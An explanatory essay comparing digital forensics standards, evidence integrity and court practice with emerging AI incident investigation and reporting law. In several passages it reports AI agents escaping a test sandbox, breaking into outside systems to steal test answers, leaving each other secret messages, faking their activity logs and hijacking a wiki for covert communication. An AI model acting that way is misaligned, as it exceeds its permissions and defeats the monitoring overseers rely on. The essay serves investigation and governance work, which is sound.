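# How digital forensics became a court-accepted science, and what AI incident investigation can borrow from it

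## What digital forensics is, and what investigating an AI incident involves

Digital forensics is the recovery and examination of data from digital devices to establish past events for a court or other tribunal. Examiners work on computers, phones, memory cards, cloud accounts and, increasingly, cars and household appliances. They look for traces that devices leave in ordinary use, such as when someone last opened a file, where a phone took a photograph, or whether someone once plugged in a memory stick. Police forces, companies, intelligence agencies and parties to civil suits all rely on this work. Self-taught police officers started the field, which has developed shared standards, tested tools and accredited laboratories in about thirty years.

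*Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the scientific basis of digital forensics for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement-science agency. It concluded that the examination of digital evidence "rests on a firm foundation based in computer science", and that the main difficulty is keeping up with the pace of change in computing. The review covered only whether the techniques are valid. It deliberately left out whether examiners use them properly, how laboratories manage bias and what limits courts set, so its conclusion doesn't rule out mistakes in applying a valid technique.

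They also estimated the number of digital forensics laboratories in the United States. No agreed list exists, so they took five partial lists (from a police chiefs' association, an accreditation body, a standards group and two training organisations), found 5,457 distinct groups on them, and used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many groups were on none. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The resulting lower bound was about 11,000 laboratories, compared with 409 publicly funded crime laboratories of all kinds. But the estimate defines a laboratory broadly, as any entity that processes or uses digital evidence, including prosecutors' offices and corporate security teams.

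### One examination from start to finish

Lyle and colleagues sort an examiner's work into seven tasks: protect the original data, acquire a copy, verify it, recover deleted material, navigate the contents, extract the relevant items and analyse them. In one of their examples, a serial killer in Kansas known as BTK (for "bind, torture, kill") sent taunting messages to the police, one of them on a removable storage device. The published account starts with the recovery of a deleted file, so the earlier steps described here are those an examiner would ordinarily take with such a device.

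Connecting a device to a computer can alter its data. For instance, an operating system may open files as it starts up, which changes their recorded time of last access. Examiners therefore first connect the device through a write blocker, which stops any command that would change the contents, though it cannot stop a solid-state drive from moving data around internally. They then acquire the data by copying every byte, including areas the device lists as empty, into a file called a forensic image. They also compute a hash, a short number derived from all the data, so that they can later check that the image has not changed. If anyone alters even one byte, the hash will almost certainly be different.

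Examiners can recover deleted files because deletion often leaves the content in place. The file system, which keeps track of the files on a device, marks the space as free, and the content stays there until something overwrites it. An examiner can follow leftover records to the file's old location or, if no records survive, scan the free space for the patterns that mark the beginning and end of particular kinds of file. The results need careful interpretation because a reconstructed file may contain pieces of two different files, and some of the data may date from a previous owner of the device. In the BTK case, investigators recovered a deleted document from the free space.

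Navigation means using software to interpret the raw bytes as folders, files and records, much as the original computer would have displayed them. This step can also go wrong, because a tool with incomplete support for a file system may show only some of the files. The examiner then extracts whatever is relevant. In this case, that was the document's metadata, the information that software stores about a document alongside its text, which contained a first name, Dennis, and the name of an organisation.

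The remaining step was analysis, and a first name was little evidence to work from. Lyle and colleagues give three possible explanations: Dennis was an earlier user of the device, BTK had obtained someone else's file with that name in it, or Dennis was involved. The police found that the organisation's president was named Dennis Rader. The digital examination had produced a lead, and further investigation, including DNA results from a hospital specimen of his daughter's, established that he was the killer.

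The reviewers make the same point more formally with an invented horse theft. They separate three questions: whether a boot print came from the suspect's boot (source), whether he took the horse from its stall (activity), and whether he stole it (offence). The court decides the question of offence. A photograph of the horse on his phone, with a time and location attached, helps show whether he took the horse but cannot settle whether he stole it.

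### What a court does with an expert

A court deals with an expert's evidence in two stages. The judge first decides whether the evidence is admissible, meaning whether the court will hear it at all. In US federal courts, the judge asks whether the expert's method is reliable, guided by the Daubert factors, a list of considerations from a 1993 Supreme Court decision. If the evidence is admitted, the jury (or the judge, where there is no jury) decides its weight, meaning how far to believe it. Before that decision, the other side's lawyer may cross-examine the expert, questioning them in court about their method, their qualifications and anything they failed to check. The other side may also call its own expert. A correct examination can therefore be kept from the jury because the expert could not show why the method deserves trust, while a sloppy one may be admitted but persuade nobody.

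### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human intervention. Its core is a language model, which consists of weights, typically billions of numbers fixed by training. The model takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is usually a random draw weighted by those probabilities, so the same input can produce different outputs. The text that goes into the model is called its context. As Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, assembles the context from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's prompt and other material, such as a web page or an email. Some of the model's outputs are tool calls, which are requests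 in a fixed format to run a command, search the web or make a purchase. The scaffolding carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. It also logs the inputs, outputs and tool calls if the developers have set it up to do so.

An ordinary digital examination can cover much of this. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. They installed it on a virtual computer, performed one action at a time, took a disk image after each and compared successive images to see which files had changed. This is a well-established way to learn what traces an unfamiliar program leaves. They found that OpenClaw keeps a transcript of each session that records every tool call with its arguments and result, and that deleting a session only renames the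 transcript.

The records have gaps, however. The separate runtime logs last only about 24 hours, and OpenClaw does not store the full context the model received at a given moment. Its transcripts may include the model's "reasoning", but only in the form the model's provider sent, which for several leading models is a summary. An examiner with the disk can therefore reconstruct much of what the agent did, but less of the information it was working from.

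### What counts as an AI incident, and as investigating one

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. This definition is a little too narrow for an investigator. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that near misses are also worth learning from. It cites recent cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, went beyond their intended limits and got into outside systems. A sensible definition therefore covers any event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside what it had permission to do.

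The Anthropic case illustrates what investigating an AI incident can involve. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that several of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The company reviewed more than 141,000 items from its cybersecurity testing. For one incident, it also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, ran the model on the edited version, and found that the model still took offensive actions. Any digital examiner would recognise the review as a search of records, but rerunning the model was an experiment on the system itself, which had no equivalent in the BTK examination.

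AI incident investigation is the work done after such an event to establish what the AI system did and why. The literature usually calls it "AI forensics", which is confusing because many authors also use that term for using AI to help examine other evidence, such as sorting through a suspect's photographs. According to *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), most research so far has treated AI as an aid to the investigator rather than as the thing under investigation.

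*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes investigation from two more related activities, auditing and routine monitoring. Auditing takes place before release and concerns what a system might do. Routine monitoring follows a running system and treats its logs as operational data, which nobody expects to defend in court. An investigation looks back at one particular event, usually with access to only part of the system, and its findings have to survive a challenge. Even after the fault is gone, when an engineer could stop, an investigator has to convince people who would much prefer a different answer.

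Their invented running example shows how hard that may be. A financial advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model, with access to a document store and a tool for executing transactions. Over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Several of the possible causes look alike from the outside. Someone may have tampered with the training data, planted a false entry in the document store, or hidden instructions in a text that the assistant processed. The provider may have updated the model, or the checks on the transaction tool may have been weak. There may also have been no attack, and the model may have worked as built but produced a harmful output.

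### A field seven years old

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, named the field of AI forensics and proposed it as a branch of digital forensics. They listed questions familiar to accident investigators: what sequence of events led to the failure, whether someone acted maliciously, who is responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented it. They sorted the evidence by whether it lies in the system's training, the hardware and software it runs on, the application around it, or the model. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, used a fictitious case to examine whether a given AI system "did it", and why.

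The founding definition covers only "failures in AI-enabled systems". Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) object in *FALC* that this excludes cases where a system worked as intended but somebody used it to commit a crime, such as when a chatbot competently helps a fraudster. They are right, and this is a good reason to define the subject by the harmful event rather than by a fault in the system.

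Seven years later, the field still has no standards, tools or body of trained investigators comparable to those for disks, according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun. They also say that nobody has yet evaluated their proposed procedure across a set of real investigations. Pustozerova and colleagues found no reporting standard for security incidents involving agents.

Staeves and colleagues listed the traces that an AI system leaves from planning through to use, paired them with questions an investigator might ask, and judged in each case whether existing methods would be adequate. They judged that existing methods are mostly adequate for the material around the model (company documents, version histories, access records) and can establish what actions an agent took. New techniques are needed to link those actions to what a user asked for, and to work out a model's purpose and capabilities from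 the model itself. They acknowledge that these are judgements, and they checked their list of traces against only one real investigation, the US National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Most of the AI-related items in that file were policies, procedures and other company paperwork. This suggests that conventional evidence can take an inquiry into an AI system a long way, though a case involving a 2018 car may not be representative of other AI systems.

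Digital forensics was once in a similar position, with plenty of cases but little that would convince a sceptical judge. The institutions behind examiners have since changed more than the skill of individual examiners. The field now has common standards, ways of proving that evidence is intact, tests of tools, certificates for people and accreditation for laboratories. But those institutions grew up around devices whose data can be preserved and whose behaviour can be tested on another device of the same model. An examiner can keep a forensic image for years and hand it to an opposing expert, who will find the same bytes in it. To learn where a phone records the cars it has connected to, an examiner can connect another phone of the same model to a known car and look. With an AI system, the provider may have replaced the model before the investigator arrives, and even the right model may behave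 differently on the next run. So the question is which institutions made courts accept digital forensics, and which of them depend on features that AI systems lack.

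## How examiners agreed on common standards

Police forces were examining computers before anyone had written down how to do it. In 1984 the FBI's laboratory started a programme for magnetic media (disks and tapes), which grew into its Computer Analysis and Response Team. Other American agencies set up their own small groups, and in many police forces the work fell to whichever officer knew something about computers. According to a 2009 report on forensic science by the US National Academy of Sciences, digital forensics "did not start in forensic laboratories".

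These officers mostly learned from each other. Around 1990 some of them founded the International Association of Computer Investigative Specialists (IACIS), a non-profit that trained police and certified examiners. Because its courses had to teach specific procedures, examiners picked up common habits from them well before the field agreed on rules.

The first international attempt to set rules for computer evidence was a 1993 conference that the FBI hosted at its academy in Quantico, Virginia. Delegates from 26 countries judged that the field was not ready for standards and agreed to share experience between agencies instead. They were probably right. Two years later, a US Secret Service survey found that 70% of the agencies doing this work had no written manual of procedures, which would have made their methods hard to standardise. In 1995 the agencies founded the International Organization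 on Computer Evidence (IOCE) to continue the discussion.

In December 1997 ministers of the G8, a group of eight large industrial countries, adopted an action plan against high-tech crime that called for forensic standards for retrieving and authenticating electronic data. Courts increasingly needed evidence from computers abroad, and they had little reason to trust a foreign police force's private methods. The G8 asked IOCE for international principles. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a group of practitioners formed in 1998, did the drafting in the United States.

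### The British and international principles

Britain already had a text. The Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO) had published a good practice guide on computer evidence in the late 1990s, and its four principles are still the best-known statement of what examiners owe a court:

1. Nobody working for the police should change data that a court may later rely on.
2. Anyone who has to access the original data must be competent to do so, and able to explain in evidence why they did it and what effect it had.
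3. Examiners must keep a record of everything they did to the evidence. An independent third party should be able to follow the same process and get the same result.
4. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for seeing that everyone follows the law and these principles.

The competence requirement matters because an examiner often cannot get data out of a phone or a running computer without altering something on it. The guide allows this exception to its ban on changing data if someone who understands the alteration can account for it in court.

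SWGDE addressed its draft to organisations rather than individual officers. It required any agency that handled digital evidence to maintain a quality system with written procedures, which managers had to review every year. The procedures had to be generally accepted in the field or supported by scientifically gathered data.

In October 1999 IOCE's delegates met in London, compared the British guide with the American draft and unanimously approved five principles. By 2001 the G8 had a version with six. Under it, general forensic principles apply to digital evidence as to any other kind. Seizing the evidence should not change it. Anyone who needs to access the original should be trained to do so. Examiners must document all seizure, access, storage and transfer, and keep the records available for review. Each person is responsible for what happens to the evidence while they hold it, and each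 agency for complying with the principles.

The G8's international text requires records that somebody can review, while the British ACPO guide also requires that a third party be able to reach the same result. The difference hardly matters for a disk, but with an AI system whose output varies from run to run, an investigator could meet the G8's standard without meeting ACPO's.

### Why agreement was possible

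Mark Pollitt led the FBI's computer forensics team and took part in these negotiations. His later account of them points to four conditions for agreement. One was the example of an earlier working group, whose form SWGDE copied. DNA typing had reached the courts in the late 1980s, and laboratory scientists had responded to legal challenges by forming that group to write guidelines for their discipline. Steve Johnson, a retired police supervisor who promotes forensic standards for a NIST programme, dates this first group to 1988.

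Examiners who had never met were also working on similar personal computers and expecting similar questions from defence lawyers, and they had separately learned to leave the original evidence unaltered and write everything down. The London delegates therefore had to reconcile two wordings of rules that most of them already followed. Governments were asking for a result, which gave the agencies a reason to finish. Lastly, SWGDE drafted its text in the format of the manual used by the body it expected to accredit digital laboratories, so a laboratory director could fit the new rules into a quality system that already existed for fingerprints and drugs.

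A fair criticism is that police practice set the rules and research came afterwards. The principles were already written when academics and practitioners held the first Digital Forensic Research Workshop in Utica, New York, in August 2001. The workshop defined the field by its use of "scientifically derived and proven methods", which was more an aim than an account of existing practice. Under SWGDE's earlier draft, either general acceptance or scientific data could support a procedure, so a procedure could qualify because examiners commonly used it, even if nobody had measured how well it worked.

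The lack of experimental testing doesn't make the six principles wrong, since they concern honest handling, and nobody needs an experiment to see that an examiner should keep notes. But a laboratory can follow all six and still misread a timestamp, and the principles offer no way to find out how often that happens.

### Who maintains the standards now

SWGDE still writes most of the American guidance, though it nearly didn't survive. According to Johnson, most of the other 22 scientific working groups lost their federal funding in 2013. NIST then created the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), which reviews forensic standards and lists the ones it endorses on a public registry. None of OSAC's original 23 specialist subcommittees covered digital evidence, but it added one later. In 2022 SWGDE became a formal standards developer, which made its documents eligible for the registry.

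In early 2024 Johnson counted five digital evidence standards there. The current list, on NIST's *Digital Evidence Subcommittee* page, has thirteen. Ten come from SWGDE and cover subjects such as cloud services, vehicle systems and tool testing. The other three come from ASTM, a general standards organisation. OSAC added versions of two SWGDE documents as recently as October 2026, so the texts are still changing.

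The main international standard is ISO/IEC 27037, published in 2012, which gives guidance on identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. Companion standards cover the choice of investigative methods (27041), analysis and interpretation (27042) and the overall investigation process (27043).

Use of the American standards is largely voluntary and appears to be low. Johnson reports that 152 forensic organisations of all kinds had declared that they fully or partly implement standards on the registry. NIST's reviewers estimate that there are at least 11,000 digital forensics laboratories alone. The size of the gap suggests that many laboratories do not follow the standards, although some surely follow them without filing a declaration.

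### What counts as a reportable AI incident

Nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent of the G8 principles for AI incidents. Lawmakers have started instead with which events a company must report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ on whether an event that harmed nobody counts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near misses. The OECD's definition of an incident and the EU's definition of a "serious incident" both require actual harm. California's SB 53, which covers the most powerful models and took effect in January 2026, requires harm with one exception.

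| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, with no minimum severity | None; voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
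| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with "systemic risk") | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for other serious harm |
| California SB 53 (frontier models) | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; or a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, where this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

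The EU and California require reports of different AI incidents. Under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment would be reportable, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. It would not be reportable under California's SB 53 because it falls far short of "catastrophic", which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage. But if a model falsified its logs to escape its developer's monitoring and the developer caught it before any damage, SB 53 might require a report, while Article 73 would not.

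The hardest real case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. Their safety filters were off, and the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked whether SB 53's definition required OpenAI to report this. Three of the four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so only the deception category could apply, and only if all of its several elements were present.

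Arnold and Llerena thought it possible that the models had used deceptive techniques against their developer, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. They also thought it arguable that the behaviour had occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, because the test was meant to measure hacking on a set task, not deception or attacks on real companies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the opposite view, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording favours a narrower reading of that exclusion. The most doubtful element was whether the event demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

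On 10 August an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Later that month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That is considerably better evidence of deception than was public at the time of the hearing. It would not settle the question of catastrophic risk, but it illustrates a defect in the definition that Arnold and Llerena had already pointed out. A company has to know what an investigation would find before it can tell whether the law requires the report that might prompt that investigation. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition.

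In Europe, by contrast, the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), though the paper warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. Lawyers still dispute the legal basis for a duty to report. The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies once a model escapes from a test and affects real systems.

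A second OpenAI case fits the categories even less well. Its agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied. OpenAI filed a report anyway, and the Commission would not say when. Outside researchers had found the agents, which is a problem for rules that depend on the company noticing first.

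### When the EU duties apply

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June to the Digital Omnibus, an amending law. That law postponed most of the duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Article 73 binds the providers of high-risk systems, so in practice its reporting deadlines will apply from the same dates. Companies will therefore have to report cases like the refused loan, but they do not have to yet.

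The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Article 55 already applies, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards.

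Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider that reports a serious incident must then investigate it. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is a weaker form of ACPO's first principle, since the provider may make the change once it has given notice.

### Are Pollitt's conditions present for AI incidents?

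Governments clearly want AI incidents reported. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since followed, and in November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. But the G8 had asked for a method, with standards for retrieving and authenticating data, while the new laws mainly require notification. On the Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, companies report what went wrong and the likely cause, but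 they decide how to find out.

Organisations have many examples to copy, including digital forensics, but they are copying different ones. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's form identifies a system by serial or batch number and software version, much as one would identify a faulty appliance. The OECD's framework focuses on how people were using the system, while Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has proposed asking for detailed technical documentation. These differences reflect a disagreement about whether a report should explain an incident or merely flag it for someone else to investigate. Even "end date" is ambiguous, because it could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

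AI incident investigators have largely not arrived at common standards independently. The agreement so far comes from legislators and officials adopting each other's wording. New York and Illinois use California's definition, and the European Commission's draft guidance, circulated in Italy as *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is meant to align with the OECD's framework wherever possible. ACPO and SWGDE agreed because many examiners had tried things on real cases and found out separately what worked. AI incident investigators have few cases so far, and those they have are hard to compare. California keeps companies' incident reports closed to public records requests, and the state's own summaries begin only in 2027 (CalMatters, 2025).

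Voluntary disclosure may help somewhat. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which also describes how the company investigates such cases. If other developers also published their procedures, outsiders could at least check whether those procedures agree.

AI incident investigation has no settled counterpart to the remaining condition, an accrediting body whose format the drafters could adopt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on two general management standards for AI, ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Such standards cover how an organisation manages the risks of AI and were never meant as guidance for examining a system after an incident.

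In the 1990s, digital examiners had years of casework before much law was made for them, but AI incident investigators are getting deadlines and fines before they have much casework to generalise from. The G8 could also give its request to an organisation of professional computer examiners, whereas the Commission and California have no comparable body to ask. For now, the first account of an incident usually comes from the company whose system caused it.

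## Showing that evidence has not changed

Evidence has integrity if it has not changed since a stated moment. Integrity differs from authenticity, which means that an item is what someone claims it is, and from truth. Suppose the police copy a letter from a suspect's laptop. The copy has integrity if it matches the file they found. It is authentic as the suspect's letter only if the suspect wrote it, and even then the letter may contain lies. Digital examiners have excellent ways of proving integrity, but these do not prove authenticity or truth.

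### Write blocking, imaging and hashing

An examiner attaches a write blocker to a seized disk before doing anything else, even copying the files. RFC 3227, *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), warns system administrators against copying programs such as tar and xcopy, which alter the access time of every file on the system. Investigators could then no longer tell from those times which files the suspect had opened last.

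The examiner next makes the forensic image, then a second copy to work on so that the image stays untouched. Copying is dependable because, as Lyle and colleagues explain, it relies on established engineering, such as codes that detect and correct transmission errors.

To show that the image matches the disk, the examiner computes a hash of each. SHA-256, a common algorithm from a US government standard, turns any input, whether three letters or a whole disk, into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 digits from 0 to 9 and a to f. Programmers check their software against published examples known as test vectors. DI Management's *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3* gives the hash of "abc", and the test files for the programming language Go also give the hash of "abcd":

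```
abc   ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223
      b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad

abcd  88d4266f d4e6338d 13b845fc f289579d
      209c8978 23b9217d a3e16193 6f031589
```

Adding one letter changed nearly every character of the hash. The two hashes agree at 7 of the 64 positions, and two unrelated strings would agree at about 4. There are 2^256 possible hashes (a number with 78 digits), so an accidental change has a negligible chance of leaving the hash the same, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. But a mismatch shows only that something changed, since a failing sector on an old disk produces one just as surely as a forged letter does.

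The hash also needs protection, since anyone who can edit an image can compute a new hash and replace the old one. This is one reason for the chain of custody. Brezinski and Killalea recommend that it record who found and collected the evidence, where and when they did so, who has handled or examined it since, who held it and when, and how they stored it. It should also document every transfer, including the shipping number. They also recommend severely restricting access and making unauthorised access detectable. If the record shows that the hash and the image were kept separately, a forger would have needed access to both.

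### A certificate in place of a witness

Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets parties in US federal courts authenticate a digital copy without a live witness. Instead, a qualified person certifies in writing that they checked the copy's hash and found it identical to the original's. The rule took effect on 1 December 2017, according to the Colorado Judicial Branch. The drafting committee explained in its note, which appears in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, that parties were often paying for a witness to vouch for a copy, only for the other side to concede that it was authentic or leave the point unchallenged.

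The certificate must contain whatever the witness would have had to say in court. The party relying on it must also give notice, so that the opponent can decide whether to contest the copy, perhaps with an expert. Besides hashes, the committee left room for "other reliable means of identification provided by future technology".

The certificate establishes only that the copy matches the original, although the rule describes this as authentication. The committee said explicitly that a defendant can still, for example, object that the material is hearsay or dispute having put it on the drive.

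### The laptop of Rona Wilson

That last dispute arose in India over the laptop of the activist Rona Wilson. Police from Pune seized it on 17 April 2018 and arrested him that June. The authorities accused him of instigating violence at a commemoration of the Battle of Bhima Koregaon, belonging to a banned communist party, and conspiring to assassinate the prime minister. His lawyers listed the ten documents from the laptop that mattered most to the prosecution and hired Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics firm, to examine the police's forensic images.

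Arsenal's president set out its findings for the court in *Report I* (Spencer, 2021), which concluded that an attacker had access to the laptop for just over 22 months and planted all ten documents. By his account, the attack began on 13 June 2016, when someone using a co-defendant's email account talked Wilson into opening what looked like a document. Opening it led to the installation of NetWire, a program for controlling a computer remotely. The attacker later created and hid a folder, then delivered the ten documents to it between March 2017 and 6 April 2018, eleven days before the police came.

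Several separate traces support this. The Windows file system normally gives a document an identifier when someone creates or first opens it, and none of the ten had one. Some of the most incriminating documents came from Word 2010 or 2013, but Arsenal found no sign that the laptop had ever had a version later than 2007. For another document, Arsenal recovered records of the whole delivery. An archive file arrived, followed by an unpacking program falsely named "Adobe.exe". The program extracted the document, and the attacker then deleted both the program and the archive. Arsenal found some of these records in space the disk listed as empty, which an ordinary file copy would have missed.

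Spencer told The Wire that the hash values from when the images were made matched those Arsenal computed when it received them. The police completed the images on 8 and 10 October 2018 and Arsenal received them in July 2020, so the match shows that nobody altered the copies in between. It does not show whether anyone altered the original data in the 22 months before the seizure, or in the nearly six months between the seizure and the imaging. For those six months, a court would need custody records, or earlier hashes if the police took any.

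(The hashes in the report are MD5, an older algorithm for which researchers can construct two different files with the same hash. Exploiting this would have meant preparing both versions before anyone computed the hash, so it is a minor worry here.)

India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) rejects Arsenal's conclusion as a "distortion of facts", according to ThePrint's *Bhima Koregaon suspect’s laptop was hacked to plant evidence, US firm claims*. NewsClick's *Bhima Koregaon* reports an NIA official's statement that nothing in the Pune forensic laboratory's report suggested that evidence had been planted. This rebuttal is weak unless the laboratory looked for signs of an intruder. Lyle and colleagues warn that deliberate changes can be hard to detect and that finding them depends on the examiner's skill.

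Arsenal's findings also call for caution, because the defence hired it and because Spencer himself told the journalist Kris Olson that about 95 percent of claims of forged or planted digital evidence prove baseless. The best reason to take the report seriously is that others can check it. Spencer writes that any competent examiner with the two images can replicate the findings, with the possible exception of those about the attacker's wider network. The case is still in the courts. Benwal (2026) reports in *Bhima Koregaon Case* that a special court refused in August 2026 to cancel the bail of four of Wilson's co-accused.

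The image's integrity mattered here, though it could not show who put the letters on the laptop. Because the image was a complete and unaltered copy, the defence could search the same bytes as the prosecution and find things the prosecution had not reported. If the police had browsed the laptop before copying it, they might have overwritten the deleted records Arsenal relied on.

### Collecting the most short-lived evidence first

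Arsenal also had some luck. The contents of a computer's memory are normally lost when the power goes off, but Windows saves them to disk when the computer hibernates, and the file from the last hibernation had captured NetWire while it was running.

For this reason, Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to follow an order of volatility, collecting first whatever will vanish soonest. Their example starts with the processor's registers and cache, then moves to main memory and the tables of running programs and network connections, then temporary files, then the disk. Logs held on other machines, the physical configuration and archived media come last. They advise against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, and against trusting the programs on it, which an intruder may have replaced.

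Capturing a machine's memory can conflict with the aim of changing nothing, because the capture program runs on that machine and overwrites some of the memory. ACPO's second principle permits this.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun have adapted the order to AI systems. Their nine levels run from the most volatile to the most stable:

| Level | Evidence | When it disappears or changes | What recovery depends on |
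|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips, including the model's intermediate calculations | Within or between requests | Instruments installed before the incident; largely aspirational today |
| 2 | The full context given to the model | Usually with the request | Somebody having logged or intercepted it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Once transmitted | A capture already running |
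| 4 | Main memory of the host computer, including the agent software's state | When the software stops or overwrites it | Ordinary memory forensics, though tools for reading AI software's data are immature |
| 5 | Logs of requests, responses and routing | When the operator deletes them | Logging having been switched on |
| 6 | Retrieval store (the documents the system searches for material to add to its context) | Whenever someone adds, removes or re-indexes documents | A snapshot from the right time |
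| 7 | Records of the agent's actions, and its accumulated memory | As the agent adds to or rewrites them | The agent software having saved them |
| 8 | Model weights and saved training checkpoints | Rarely | Access to the provider's copy |
| 9 | Training data and the record of how the model was made | Most stable of all | The original developer's cooperation |

The order is a proposal without measured lifetimes, which will vary with how each operator sets up its system. It fits the one agent that Gruber and Hilgert examined in detail, OpenClaw, whose runtime logs (level 5) disappear much sooner than its session transcripts (level 7).

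For an investigator, AI systems differ from laptops mainly in the first three levels. Police who seize a switched-off laptop have lost its memory but still have the disk, which usually holds most of the evidence. The closest record of why an AI system acted as it did is the context it was given, which is normally gone within seconds unless someone arranged before the incident to keep it.

### Who can reach the evidence that lasts

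The evidence at the stable end of the list is often the most useful for finding a cause. If someone poisoned the training data, the proof is probably in that data. But the companies that made the model usually keep the weights and training data, while someone else suffers the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion, in which the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to reach.

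In their invented case of the financial assistant, the advice firm can save its prompts, logs, retrieval store and records of tool calls, but it does not have the model. The model's provider can also preserve the weights and the data used for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). A regulator who arrives later has the reported outputs, a version number and whatever the firm hands over, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

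The injured party rarely has the short-lived evidence either, so "inversion" makes the pattern sound neater than it is. A client who lost money in this case would probably have a transcript of the conversation and some bank statements. The firm is best placed to provide the items in the middle of the list, but only if it kept records. Separately, the provider may not cooperate.

### What a hash can fix in place

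Model weights are the easiest AI evidence to preserve. They stay the same until someone trains the model further, so an investigator can hash them like a disk image and detect any later change. The same method works for a fixed set of training data. If a provider has modified a model since the incident, fingerprinting methods may help show that one version derives from the other, although this is weaker evidence than a matching hash.

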